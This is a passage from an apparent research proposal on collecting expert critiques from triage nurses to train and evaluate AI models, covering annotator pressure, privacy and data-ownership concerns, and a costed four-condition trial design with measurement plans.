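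Review by managers can also distort critiques. Drawing on industry interviews and practitioners' accounts, Zou and Xu describe pipelines in which annotators submit work, have it rejected and redo it. They say, without giving figures, that within months the annotators stop noticing when text sounds machine-written and their own writing gets worse. They also warn that experts who feel judged may become defensive and give tidy reasons they didn't have at the time, or may show off and drift away from what decided their judgment. The nurse is more likely to admit that she nearly accepted the chatbot's reply if the person reading her answer doesn't decide whether she gets more work.

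Choosing interview cases by response time requires some tracking, and concerns about surveillance make that harder. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) reports that the privacy group noyb is filing complaints about how Scale AI's training platform, Outlier, tracks its 900,000 workers. A developer could limit the tracking to the time between opening a case and voting, tell the experts about it, and never use it to set their pay.

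### Who owns the expertise and the recordings?

Probes ask experts to share the methods they rely on, and experts can see that this could help automate their jobs. One teaching consultant in Szymanski and colleagues' study complained of giving the program "all my tips and tricks" while it was trying to take their job. Most of the consultants, though, doubted that a chatbot could do everything they did. They were also helping colleagues at their own university, and said they would have been less comfortable contributing to a commercial product.

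Paid annotators usually contribute to a commercial product. An article featured on Longreads argues that each such job lasts only until machines can mimic the work, and that people will eventually run out of skills to sell. An expert who believes this has good reason to answer the probes correctly but keep her best cues to herself. Nobody would notice, because a critique with one cue missing still looks complete.

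Szymanski and colleagues suggest that consent forms should state whether the developer will use a contribution for training, evaluation or deployment. They also propose licence-style agreements that limit use and settle who owns the material. Experts might receive acknowledgement, authorship or a share of the rights to what the system produces. Shared rights would be hard to administer for a model trained on millions of examples, but fairly easy for a rubric that came from six nurses.

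The developers in that study wanted to record real consultations but gave up the idea because recording could have changed the conversations and discouraged people from seeking help. Recordings can also leak. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies, confirmed a security breach. A hacking group published samples of what it said was Mercor's data, reportedly including two videos of contractors talking to the company's AI systems.

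The law firm Hausfeld is suing Mercor on behalf of people whose data may have leaked. According to Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, the complaint cites reports that the stolen data included about three terabytes of video and identity documents, and alleges that Mercor held facial biometrics and screenshots from contractors' own devices. Plaintiffs have also accused Mercor of using recorded job interviews to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. These are allegations, but they show the risk of one company storing everything together.

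A developer who wants a recording to check summaries against could record only sound, since video of the expert's face isn't needed. The developer could store the recording apart from names and identity documents, and delete it on an agreed date after someone has checked the transcript. Using the expert's voice to train a speech model should need separate permission.

### The missing trial

To separate the effect of the questions from that of the extra time, researchers could run a trial with 48 triage nurses and 54 cases, each with two replies from a model. Every nurse would spend an hour in each of four conditions:

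| Condition | What the nurse does after voting | Cases in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | Explains her choice in a comment box | 24 |
| "Write more" | Does the same, then gets requests to add anything else until six minutes are up | 10 |
| Fixed probes | Answers written probes for the rest of the six minutes | 10 |
| Interview | Answers a live interviewer for the rest of the six minutes | 10 |

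The cases each nurse gets in each condition would be assigned at random, with every case appearing in all four conditions over the whole trial. The "write more" condition controls for time because it allows as much time per case as the probes do.

Using the same nurses in both conditions removes differences in skill, but it lets habits carry over. A nurse who has spent an hour answering "What did you expect to find that wasn't there?" may begin to mention missing things on her own. The researchers should start 12 nurses in each condition and also analyse everyone's first hour separately. If the probes help in the first hour but not overall, habits from the prompted condition have probably carried over into the unprompted one.

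The interview hour costs $160 instead of $100, so to compare the methods at equal cost, the researchers can use about six of each nurse's ten interviews, chosen at random. They also need several interviewers who did not help invent the method.

### What to measure

The simplest outcome to measure is the number of verified cues. A model would first rewrite every critique as a plain list of points, so that reviewers can't tell which condition it came from, and someone would check the lists against the originals. Two clinicians would then decide separately whether each cue is in the case and whether it matters medically. The researchers should leave out any cue that a strong model already mentions when it critiques the same reply by itself, and count the rest per case and per hour. If the probes produce twice as many new cues per case as short comments but the nurse gets through fewer than half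 as many cases, the developer gets fewer new cues per hour.

Counting cues doesn't show whether they reflect the nurse's judgment, so two weeks later each nurse would vote without comment on 30 new cases and again on ten old ones. A model would predict her votes on the new cases using only her critiques from one condition. The repeated votes would show how consistent she is. If she reverses herself on two of the ten old cases, no method can be expected to predict her votes much better than 80% of the time.

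The model should also make predictions from another nurse's critiques, and from the most common vote among the other nurses. If a colleague's critiques work as well, this nurse's critiques are probably contributing general nursing knowledge rather than anything particular to her or him. That may be all a developer needs, but one nurse's interview could then serve for all of them. Many of the new cases should be ones on which nurses disagreed in a pilot, because the most common vote predicts a nurse's answers well enough on the remaining cases.

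Thirty votes from each of 48 nurses give 1,440 predictions per condition. The trial would probably detect a difference in accuracy of about four percentage points between two conditions. This assumes that on a fifth of the votes, one set of critiques leads to the right prediction and the other to the wrong one, and it allows a little for the similarity between votes by the same nurse. Including the hour of later voting, the nurses would cost $24,000 and the interviewers about $2,900, before editing, checking and analysis.

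Developers care most about whether a model improves after training, but that is the hardest outcome to measure at this scale. For $4,800, the cost of 48 nurses for an hour, they could collect 1,152 short critiques, 480 sets of written answers or 300 interviews. Even with thousands of written explanations, Nvidia's 2024 judge did worse than one trained on votes. With a few hundred, it would be more realistic to turn the responses from each method into a rubric, have a model revise its replies using that rubric, and ask nurses who took no part in the trial to compare the revised replies blind.

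A larger second stage could then train copies of one model on sets of critiques that cost the same to collect. One copy should learn from votes alone and another from model-written critiques, since those cost almost nothing. Each set would need several training runs, because results vary from run to run. Before seeing any scores, the researchers should also decide which saved version of each model to test. If the fixed probes have done no better than "write more" on cues or predictions, there is little reason to pay for this stage.
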